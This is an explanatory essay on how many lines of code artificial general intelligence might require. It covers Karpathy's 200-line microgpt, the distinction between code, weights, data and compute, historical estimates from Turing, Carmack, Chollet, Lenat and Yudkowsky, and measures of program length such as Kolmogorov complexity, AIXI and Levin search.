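# How Much Code Would Artificial General Intelligence Need?

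## Code, weights, data and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Some programmers and researchers think the core program of such a machine would need only thousands or tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions for a web browser. John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, estimated "a few tens of thousands of lines" in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in 2023.

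In modern AI, people write a program that describes how to learn and run it on a large body of data. The resulting abilities are stored in a large set of numbers that nobody writes by hand. The claim would be hard to believe if programmers had to write down every ability themselves. A line count measures only the code, so judging the claim requires knowing what the other parts of the system are.

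### A language model small enough to read

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are large ones. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a very small one written in 200 lines of Python. Those lines contain everything needed to train and run the model, and they use no outside libraries. The model trains on a list of 32,033 first names and generates plausible new ones, such as "karia" and "vialan".

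The program first turns text into numbers, which serve only as labels. It assigns one number to each of the 26 lowercase letters and a 27th to a marker for the beginning and end of a name. These 27 units are called tokens. Large models use longer tokens, so a common word is a single token and a rare word is split into several, which gives a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens.

Given the name "emma", the model then has to predict "e" from the start marker, "m" from what precedes it, and so on to the end marker, for a total of five predictions. For each one, it produces 27 scores, which the program converts into probabilities that add up to 1.

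The loss measures how bad a prediction was. If the model assigned probability *p* to the correct token, the loss is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Giving all 27 tokens equal probability produces a loss of about 3.3, and microgpt starts near there. After 1,000 rounds of training, its loss is around 2.37, equivalent to choosing among about 11 equally likely tokens instead of 27. This modest improvement is enough for the output to look like names.

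Training adjusts 4,192 numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, which start out random. The program calculates its scores by multiplying and adding the weights together with the incoming tokens, so different weights give different predictions. To improve the weights, the program works out how much the loss would rise or fall if each one went up slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Karpathy illustrates it with the formula *L* = *ab* + *a*, where *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. Raising *a* by 0.001 raises *L* by 0.004, so the gradient for *a* is 4; for *b* it is 2. Reducing *L* therefore means lowering both numbers, *a* faster than *b*. Gradient descent moves all 4,192 weights a small step in the directions that reduce the loss, then repeats the process with the next name. (Karpathy uses a refined version called Adam, which sets the size of each step from running averages of recent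 gradients.) The run takes about a minute on his laptop.

The model in microgpt is a transformer, a design from 2017 that underlies today's large language models. A transformer alternates two operations. The first, attention, scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current position and blends in information from those tokens according to the scores. The second uses a small network to process each position separately. One attention step and one such network make a layer. Microgpt has a single layer, while large models have a hundred or more. The function that defines the transformer in Karpathy's file is under forty lines long.

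Pretraining is training a model to predict the next token over a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue documents but is not yet a chatbot. Developers then train it with the same algorithm on curated conversations instead. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, which are scored by a person, another model, or an automatic check, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A task with a way of scoring attempts is called a training environment. In Karpathy's view, none of this changes the core algorithm, because the model is still training on documents, some of which it wrote.

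### The four parts

Four things went into the name generator: code, weights, data and compute. The code is 200 lines that a person wrote. The weights are 4,192 numbers set during training. The data is a file of names, which the program shuffles before reading only the first 1,000, one per round. Compute is the amount of calculation, in this case a minute of a laptop's time. For larger systems, compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

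These parts can vary more or less independently. Replace the names with a file of city names or short poems and, as Karpathy points out, the rest of the code can stay as it is, although the trained model will be a different one. The weights can also grow enormously while the code barely moves. If *w* is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and *n* is the number of layers, then the microgpt code creates

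weights = 70*w* + 12*nw*².

The first term covers the lookup tables for letters and positions and the final scoring step; the second covers the layers. Karpathy sets *w* to 16 and *n* to 1, which gives 4,192 weights. Raising *w* to 56 gives 41,552, making the model about ten times larger without lengthening the program. With a width of 10,000 and 100 layers, roughly the dimensions Karpathy gives for large production models, the same 200 lines describe a model of about 120 billion weights.

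They describe it but could not train it in any useful time, because plain Python processes numbers one at a time. Production systems run the same mathematics on thousands of specialised chips for months, over trillions of tokens, and making that fast and reliable takes a lot more code. Much of the dispute about how long the program is concerns whether to count that extra code.

A bigger model also usually needs a different learning rate (the size of the steps in gradient descent), a different amount of data and several other adjustments, and Karpathy warns that a mistake in these at large scale can waste millions of dollars. His bigger project, *nanochat* (2025), trains a small chatbot from start to finish in around 8,000 lines of code (Willison, *nanochat*, 2025). The user sets one integer, the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings from it. Twelve layers make a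 model the size of OpenAI's first GPT. Between 24 and 26 match GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and which nanochat could equal for about $48 by March 2026. One number can set the size of the model only because somebody first worked out how the other settings depend on it and wrote those rules into the code.

Data can matter as much as code. In March 2026, the time nanochat takes to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to the project's public record. The change listed there is a switch to a different dataset, which would hardly affect the number of lines of code.

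### Which kind of general intelligence

How much code AGI needs depends on how AGI is defined, and there is no settled definition. According to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The research lab DeepMind grades systems by performance and breadth. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of tests psychologists give people.

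People who claim that AGI would need little code tend to use the term to mean a machine that can learn. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that he was after a "general agent that can learn any task that a human can". He imagined companies hiring such agents over the internet as remote employees, but he would count it as a breakthrough to build a system like a toddler, which couldn't multiply but could be taught. Steven Byrnes (2025), who expects AGI to come from an algorithm resembling the brain's, sets a harder test in *Foom & Doom 1*. His AGI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. But he also stresses learning, and points out that a person can work out how to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without being redesigned first.

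Here, AGI means what Carmack and Byrnes both take it to mean, a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can without people rebuilding it for each new one. A separate reason to prefer a definition based on learning is that researchers can measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this point, though it criticizes most current definitions of AGI.

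The choice affects the line count. If a machine qualifies by what it can already do, most of what qualifies it is in the weights, and the code is only the means of producing them. If it qualifies by what it can learn, the learning algorithm, which is code, seems to be the thing to measure. But the two overlap, because a trained model can also learn new tasks while it runs, with its weights fixed. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by placing a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% there with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same both times, so the difference came from the code around it. The organisation that runs the test cautions that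 even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

By some definitions, AGI already exists. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived, though the AGI Society notes that neither offered a definition or a test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates its arrival to the first large language models, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). If he is right, we can measure the length of the code in existing programs instead of forecasting it. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. On his view, the essential code may still be unwritten, and today's programs are at best a guide to its length.

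### Why anyone would count lines

The number of lines of code matters because it might indicate things that are harder to observe, most directly how many ideas are still missing. A short program can contain only so many. Carmack thought in 2023 that about half a dozen insights remained. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the development of current language models in about as many landmarks, from the neural networks of the 1950s through the transformer to models that reason step by step before they answer. It argues that even another advance as big as the transformer could plausibly come within a few years.

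The ideas in microgpt fit into 200 lines, but researchers needed some sixty years to arrive at them. A program can be short because it is simple or because people learned what to omit through many failed attempts, and we cannot tell which from its length.

The program's length might also affect how many people are needed to build it. One programmer could write ten thousand lines, but not the many millions in a web browser. This comparison only covers the work of typing the code, though, and if the hard part is knowing which lines to write, even a short program could take a whole field of researchers and many expensive experiments.

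The last connection has the most at stake. If a general learner needs a vast number of separate components, each built by hand, then each component adds a little, many organisations contribute, and everyone else can watch the system improve. If it needs only a few, a version that lacks one of them might do nothing remarkable until somebody supplies it. Byrnes expects something close to the second case. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has yet found, and guesses that once a system built on it does anything impressive, zero to thirty more person-years of work would take it far past human ability.

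Besides short code, Byrnes's scenario assumes that the new algorithm would need very little compute, about one gaming graphics card's worth even for training. He presents this as his own guess and does not defend it in that essay. Without that assumption, a short program might still need a data centre, and its progress would be limited by how fast its owners could add hardware. Conversely, a long program need not take long to write if AI systems write it.

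There are therefore three separate questions: how long the code is, how hard it is to find, and what follows if it is short.

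## Estimates of how much code a general AI would need

Estimates of the length of an intelligent program go back to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) thought that getting a machine to play well was mainly a problem of programming. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits (bits). Turing favoured the low end and believed that most of that capacity was used for visual memories. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the game against a blind man. By his figures, the 11th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained twice that many bits.

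He wrote about a thousand bits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work had to be thrown away. At eight bits per character, a billion bits is 125 million characters, or about three million lines of forty characters each.

Turing suggested a faster method, which was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He gave no figure for the size of the child program, and he didn't expect anyone to get it right the first time. An experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This process would resemble evolution,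 except that the experimenter could choose the changes intelligently. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

He also left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its memory.

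### Carmack's tens of thousands of lines

John Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that the code for AGI would probably be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". He thought one person could conceivably write it, and that people would then educate the result, much like Turing's child machine.

His main reason was that machine learning had made great progress with a few simple ideas, so the missing ones were probably simple too. He bet that there were fewer than six, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope, and suspected that early versions of all of them had already been published. He thought these ideas, many graphics chips and "the data that we all have access to" would be enough for general AI. He guessed that a human-level system would need thousands of those chips to run, and might cost $1,000 an hour at first.

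Carmack was clearer the next year about what he was counting. He told Dallas Innovates that he estimated the source code of GPT-3 (a language model), Imagen (an image generator) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) at thousands of lines each, excluding the large software frameworks they run on. He also argued from the small size of human DNA, as Google's co-founder Larry Page and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have done. For data, he planned to use the equivalent of a human's "entire lifetime of information and experience".

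Some people would include the frameworks in the count. When Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, posted the podcast claim to a mailing list, a member named Telmo Menezes agreed with it "in a sense". But he pointed out that a few lines of modern Python rely on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines were in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

Carmack's fame for getting a lot out of small, fast programs is weak evidence for his number, though it is partly why people take it seriously. His skill was in writing compact versions of known programs, and nobody has yet written the algorithm whose length he is estimating. By his own account, much of his early work meant taking something everybody already knew they wanted a computer to do and making it run two to ten times faster than the obvious method. In games, rockets and virtual reality, he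 could see clearly how to reach the goal, but he told Dallas Innovates that nobody knows how to build AGI.

Carmack's argument supports his estimate better than his credentials do. If a few thousand lines are enough for GPT-3 or AlphaFold, a lot of ability can come from little code. Half a dozen more ideas at several thousand lines each would also add up to tens of thousands, although Carmack doesn't derive his figure that way. The weak point is the assumption that the missing ideas will be as simple as the known ones. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the simplicity of those found so far is a biased guide to the rest. Nobody can count undiscovered ideas either, which is presumably why Carmack called his number a bet.

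### What Carmack's company has built

Carmack founded Keen Technologies to look for the missing ideas, and raised $20 million in 2022. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) announced that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had become his partner. By 2025 Carmack had a team of six and had chosen not to build on pretrained language models, according to Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*. He wanted a system that learns from a stream of its own experience, as animals do.

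Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a conference that year where he presented a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He complained that most research uses simulations that wait for the program to make its move, while the real world keeps going. This was something of a change from 2022, when he said on the podcast that AGI did not need a body and that working in real time with physical objects was "an enormous handicap".

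*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Sutton and Carmack, reports that the robot learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, from about five and a half hours of play each. The team ran each game at least four times with the same settings, for about 145 hours in all, and never had to intervene. They then transferred what the program had learned to a second robot of identical design, and the program did worse at all six games. In Pong, it moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The team let the program keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, and its performance improved.

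So a small program can learn a physical task from a few hours of experience, which is consistent with Carmack's view. But each run learned only one game, and the algorithm was a modification of known methods. The experiments tested the robot and the value of learning on it, not any of the half-dozen missing insights. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had since left to start his own lab, where he wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

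### A shorter estimate for a different program

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has given a lower estimate than Carmack. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of the March 2026 Lightcone episode *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, he believes AGI might turn out to be under 10,000 lines of code working on a large base of knowledge.

His lab, Ndea, is trying to replace gradient descent on weights with a search for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data, so his estimate is not for a neural network. He thinks a shorter explanation is more likely to hold for new cases, and that finding one should take much less data. He gives the approach a 10 to 15% chance of success. Carmack, by contrast, told Dallas Innovates that the existing tools of deep learning would almost certainly lead to AGI. Their estimates of code size are close, but they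 are guesses about different unwritten programs, so neither is much evidence for the other.

### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat worked for almost forty years on the opposite assumption. An archival history on neonvagabond.xyz traces this assumption to the Automated Mathematician, a program he wrote in the 1970s. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, and it reportedly rediscovered the prime numbers before it stopped producing interesting results. Lenat concluded that such a program makes roughly as many discoveries as it has rules. Its successor, EURISKO, could also look for new rules, but it eventually stopped producing interesting results too.

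Lenat decided that computers needed what he called, in *Computers versus Common Sense*, "the millions of pieces of general knowledge we all share". In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand as logical statements. Cyc was meant to start reading and learning for itself once it had enough knowledge. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called the software "just scaffolding" for the content, so in their view a count of lines of code would miss nearly everything that mattered.

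The economist Robin Hanson defended the Cyc project in 2008 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He found it plausible that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated architecture (the design of the program). If so, people would have to enter knowledge until a system could ask good questions and read. Hanson also predicted that machines able to use Cyc should be feasible well before machines able to use "random human writings". One reader doubted this, and another asked him whether he was imagining an AI that would skip the curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

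Language models did roughly that. Cyc never reached the point where it could improve on its own. Lenat (1995) had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years. By 2025, according to the history on neonvagabond.xyz, Cyc had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work and contained about 30 million statements, but showed no sign of general intelligence. Its known commercial uses relied on standard database and expert-system methods.

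Turing's sixty workers would have put in 3,000 person-years, so Cyc was fairly close to a test of the plan he rejected. It probably also exceeded his figure of a billion bits, since 30 million statements would reach that at about four characters each. One failed project can't show that every hand-built system would fail, and Cyc's logical notation may have been a poor choice. The failure also doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, because language models contain a huge amount of it. Lenat seems to have been right that a capable machine needs a lot of knowledge, though he was apparently wrong that people would have to type it in.

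### Yudkowsky's complex set of principles

A machine could learn all its knowledge from data and still need a long program if learning itself requires many different mechanisms. Yudkowsky (2002) defended a view of this kind in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, where he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He argued that it depends on many specialised parts that need one another, so removing one could disable the whole system rather than make it slightly less efficient, just as removing the heart kills a human.

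He argued mainly from evolution, which builds new adaptations on top of old ones and has no particular tendency to produce simple, general designs. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain intelligence the way one equation explains many physical phenomena. In his account, each project took up a single idea, such as logic or parallel processing, and dropped it when it failed to deliver everything. He gave no line count, but advised builders to assume that the problem was always harder and deeper than it looked. He still did not side with Lenat, and by 2008, in a passage that Hanson quotes, he was describing Lenat as "wasting his life on Cyc".

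In 2002 Yudkowsky regarded neural networks as useful general-purpose tools but no substitute for a complete system. Later evidence has weakened that view. A transformer repeats two simple operations, as Karpathy's 200-line program shows. Large transformers write software and reason through unfamiliar problems, although nobody designed a separate module for each ability.

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument holds up better, because it is about what a working mind contains. Training may well produce many specialised, interdependent parts inside the weights without anyone having to write them, so the mind could be as complicated as he thought even if the code is short. People still disagree about how complicated the learning algorithm must be. Byrnes's "simple(ish) core" is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2002 position, and existing systems don't show which is right if, as Byrnes and Carmack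 believe, important ideas are still missing.

### What each estimate counts

| Estimate | Size | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, adult mind, 1950 | Up to about 10⁹ bits; 3,000 person-years | Whole program, knowledge included | Hardware |
| Turing, child machine, 1950 | No figure; "rather little mechanism" | Core code | Education and other experience |
| Cyc, 1984 onward, from neonvagabond.xyz | About 30 million statements; 2,000 person-years | Knowledge, entered by hand | What the system would later learn by reading |
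| Yudkowsky, 2002 | No figure; many interdependent parts | Design of the whole mind | Knowledge gained later |
| Carmack on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022 | Tens of thousands of lines | Core code | Frameworks, data, weights |
| Menezes, replying to Clark, 2022 | No figure | Whole system, down to the operating system | Data, weights |
| Chollet in 2026, from Summify | Under 10,000 lines | Core code | Knowledge base |

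Carmack and Menezes could agree on every fact about a finished AGI and still report lengths that differ a thousandfold, because Carmack would leave out the framework and the software beneath it, while Menezes would count everything down to the operating system. Much of the gap between Carmack's and Turing's estimates also comes from what they include. At forty characters a line, Carmack's 30,000 lines come to about 10 million bits, which is about as much storage as Turing thought practicable in 1950 and a hundredth of the billion bits he estimated for the adult mind. Turing's billion bits include everything the machine would know at the start of the imitation game, whereas Carmack's figure covers only the program that learns.

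Lenat disagreed with Carmack about whether people must enter a large body of knowledge before a machine can learn well from ordinary text. Language models have shown that they needn't. It is still unknown how many separate mechanisms a general learner requires, but existing programs offer indirect evidence. If each new ability has needed another large block of core code, tens of thousands of lines is probably too low. If the new abilities came mostly from more data and compute, with small changes to the code, Carmack's range is easier to believe.

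## Choosing a measure of program length

Two people who agree on which software to count can still disagree about its length, because lines of code vary in how much they do. A Python programmer can add up the squares of a list of numbers in a three-line loop or in a single line, with the same arithmetic either way.

Counting characters removes the effect of line breaks, but a program still measures longer if it uses the name `learning_rate` instead of `lr`. Counting tokens fixes that. A token here is a name, number or symbol that the programming language treats as one unit, so `a = b + 1` has five. (Language models use a different kind of token.) But ten copies of a block of code still have ten times as many tokens as one, though the extra copies add no ideas. Compressed size handles all of these problems fairly well, because a compression program such as gzip replaces repeated text, including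 long names and indentation, with short references to earlier copies.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that a fair measure of compressed length includes the instructions for decompressing the text. Otherwise, someone could store a whole program inside the decompressor and "compress" it to a single bit. Using one ordinary compressor for every program mostly avoids this problem, because the decompressor then adds the same amount to each.

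### The shortest possible program

Kolmogorov complexity takes compression to its limit. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each introduced it independently between 1964 and 1966, according to Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. The complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops:

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

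Here *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length, and *U* is the reference machine, a general-purpose computer with a fixed programming language. The string can be any file, such as a text, source code or a set of weights. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) shows that more than 99.9% of strings of any given length cannot be shortened by more than ten bits.

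No program can compute *K* for every string. Suppose one could. Then a second program could go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a billion, and print it. That program would consist of the complexity calculator, a short loop and the number one billion, so it would be much shorter than a billion bits. Yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. (If the calculator is itself very long, a larger number leads to the same contradiction.)

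The length of any program that outputs *x* is an upper limit on *K*(*x*), and somebody may always find a shorter program. But Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that within a given system of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody is going to prove that a page of code could not have produced a large model's weights.

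### What the choice of machine can hide

The shortest program in Lisp may not be as short as the shortest one in Python. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two suitable universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) − *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every string *x*.

This is because a machine that accepts only Lisp can run a Python program if it is first given a Python interpreter written in Lisp. The total length is that of the Python program plus the interpreter, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program. The same method works in the other direction.

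The constant hardly matters for long strings. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov expected complexities measured on different reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He therefore thought the complexity of *War and Peace* was effectively uniquely defined.

But the programs here are short, and the theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this. Take an ordinary universal machine and change it so that one very short program makes it run a long program stored inside. The new machine is still universal and the theorem still holds, but the stored program's length now counts toward the constant instead of the measured program length. In a language designed this way, AGI would be one instruction long. *LT^2C^2* (2013) makes the general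 point that for any given sequence, some machine gives it minimal complexity.

Everyday programming involves a milder version of this. Microgpt includes its own code for calculating gradients. With a deep-learning framework, a programmer could replace that code with an import statement, but the gradient code would still exist inside the framework. Similarly, a compiler hides the work of turning formulas into fast machine instructions, and a chip with built-in matrix multiplication hides a loop that someone would otherwise have to write. It is fair to leave these things out of the count as long as whoever does the counting says so.

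It is therefore useful to count both the core code and the training stack. The core code determines what is computed during learning, and excludes code that only makes that computation faster or more reliable. The training stack is all the software used to train the model, including libraries, compilers and tools for running a cluster of machines.

### How much information the weights can hold

The interpreter argument also gives a limit on what a trained model can contain. Suppose training is deterministic, so that the same code, data and random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) always produce the same weights. Then one person could send another the weights without sending the weights themselves. The package would hold the code, the data, the seed and a short instruction to run the training and print the result. This package is a program that outputs the weights,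 and the shortest such program cannot be longer than it is:

*K*(weights) ≤ |code| + |data| + |seed| + *c*.

The constant *c* covers the instruction, the interpreter and markers for where each part ends. Strictly, the markers grow with the parts, but a terabyte of data needs a marker of under a hundred bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove the more general rule that running a fixed program on *x* can raise the complexity by at most a constant that depends on the program.

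A model with a trillion weights cannot contain more information than went into making it. At 16 bits per weight, the weights fill two terabytes. If the code and data used to train the model compress to one terabyte, at least half of those two terabytes is redundant.

Microgpt, for example, has 4,192 weights, which Python stores in 64 bits each, or about 33,500 bytes in total. At forty characters per line, its 200 lines of code take up 8,000 bytes. The 1,000 names it trains on take up about 7,000 bytes, at seven characters each including a separator. A slightly altered program with only those names built in could therefore regenerate the weights from about 15,000 bytes, plus Python itself, which is less than half the space the weights occupy. In the version with 120 billion weights, the weights would fill nearly a terabyte, while the program and names would still take up around 15,000 bytes.

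The model probably absorbed much less than that from the names. Finzi and colleagues estimate the amount roughly by taking the loss on each training example when the model first processes it, subtracting the finished model's loss on the same example, and adding up the differences. Microgpt's loss fell from about 3.3 to 2.37, a drop of 1.3 bits per prediction. Over some 7,000 predictions, that comes to at most about 1,200 bytes, and less if most of the drop came early. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't give a strict bound.

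Real training runs require a few more terms on the right-hand side of the formula. Large clusters may add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the rounding, so an exact description would have to record the order. The formula must also include human ratings and the responses of training environments.

A model can have learned a lot even when the bound on its complexity is low. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so the complexity of its weights is low even though they fill megabytes. But turning that short description into a strong player takes thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips. Finzi and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture the difference between the description and the trained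 player because it assumes unlimited computing power.

Some descriptions are even less practical to unpack. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) considers repeatedly choosing all the weights at random until a set fits the training data. The random seed and the number of tries then specify the network. If one set in 2ⁿ fits, writing down the number of tries takes only about *n* bits, but recovering the weights takes around 2ⁿ tries.

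### Short programs that nobody can run

If running time doesn't matter, even general intelligence has a very short description. Solomonoff's method for predicting a sequence of bits takes every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far, *x*, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup>, summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

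The probability that the next bit is 1 is then *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is *x* with a 1 added to the end. Short programs dominate the sum. If some program generates the sequence, the predictions converge on the correct bits. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) shows that the sum of (1 − the probability given to the correct bit)² over the whole infinite sequence is at most ½ ln 2 times the sequence's complexity. For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, this total error is at most about 347.

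Hutter extended the method to an agent called AIXI, which chooses actions to earn reward. It considers every program *q* that could be its environment, given everything that has happened so far, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest value of

Σ 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup> × (the plan's total future reward in *q*).

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) describes later work showing that an AIXI built on one reference machine can do badly by the standards of another, so his claim depends on the choice of machine. Nobody can run AIXI or Solomonoff's predictor, because both require sums over programs that a computer could never finish. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them all.

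Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, can be run on a computer. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program *p* a fraction 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup> of the computing time, and stops when one of them prints a correct answer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that if a program *p* can find and check an answer in time *t*, the search finishes within 2<sup>|*p*|</sup> × *t*. The factor 2<sup>|*p*|</sup> is about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is about twelve characters long. For a program with 10,000 lines of forty characters, it has more than 960,000 digits.

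Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXI-tl, has the same problem. It considers all programs up to length *l* that take at most time *t* per step. During setup, it checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overstate their expected reward. At each step, it then runs all the remaining programs and follows the one that predicts the most reward. A step takes time on the order of 2<sup>*l*</sup> × *t*, and the setup usually takes far longer. The code is still tiny, because *l* and *t* appear in it only as numbers. Raising *l* from a thousand to a million adds three digits. If a human-level program fits within these limits and passes the proof check, AIXI-tl would do at least as well by Hutter's measure.

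If compute is unlimited, a short program for general intelligence arguably exists already, but that doesn't help anyone build one. With 10²⁶ operations, and only one used per candidate, a blind search could go through every program of up to 85 bits, which is fewer than eleven characters.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) seems to point the other way. It proves that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more. For any predictor, a slightly longer program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that the predictor never learns, however much data it gets. This rules out a short program that can learn everything, but it has little bearing on AGI, which only has to learn what people can learn, and a person would also fail on a sequence designed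 to contradict their every guess.

### Adding a compute budget

The useful quantity is the length of the shortest program that does the job within a realistic compute budget. For a string *x* and a limit of *T* steps, it is

*K*<sup>T</sup>(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* within *T* steps }.

For AGI, the condition "outputs *x*" becomes "learns what a human can learn", and *T* is the amount of computation somebody could afford to buy. Raising *T* can make the shortest program shorter but never longer.

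Levin proposed a related measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length instead of limiting the running time. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (Franz, 2015) gives it as the minimum of |*p*| + log *t*. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds as much to the measure as one extra bit of code. Levin search therefore saves nothing by this measure, because it can take 2<sup>|*p*|</sup> times as long as the program it is looking for, which adds |*p*| bits, the same as writing that program down.

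The shortest program that is fast enough to be practical may be much longer than the shortest program overall, because extra code often saves time. A very short program could play perfect chess by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but it would never finish. A program that has to move within a minute needs some way of judging unfinished positions, which takes more code or a lot of learned weights. Some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones, according to a theorem by Manuel Blum that Hutter cites.

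Finzi and colleagues show a similar effect in an experiment with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, that a fixed rule updates one step at a time. The researchers trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The three rules they compared were equally short, since each lists only the outcomes for eight arrangements of neighbouring cells. The models quickly mastered one rule and learned nothing about another. On the third, they kept improving with more training, and the estimated amount of structure they had learned was large. An observer without enough computing power to apply the rule 48 times can still predict fairly well by learning the patterns the rule tends to produce, but a description of those patterns is longer than the rule.

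Hutter's 2002 paper shows one sense in which the fastest program for a problem need not be much longer than the shortest. It gives a single algorithm that looks for proofs that some other program solves the same problem faster, and switches to the fastest one found. For large enough inputs, this algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the best program with a provable, easily computed time limit. But the search for proofs adds a fixed delay that Hutter calls tremendous, so the result doesn't help when computing time is limited to a realistic amount.

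Nobody knows how large the gap is for AGI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter rejected in theory the view that intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but he partly accepted it in practice because he thought a usable system should start with special-purpose methods, probably many, to reduce the computation. Counting the code in trained systems is the best available check on how many such methods a learner needs.

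### How to count

The following procedure makes counts of different programs comparable:

1. State the task and the score that counts as success.
2. State the compute budget, including the hardware.
3. List the languages and libraries that come free. If possible, count the core code and the training stack separately.
4. Remove comments, blank lines, tests and any code that the training run never uses. Keep the settings, even if they are in a separate file.
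5. Put what remains into a standard layout and count the lines.
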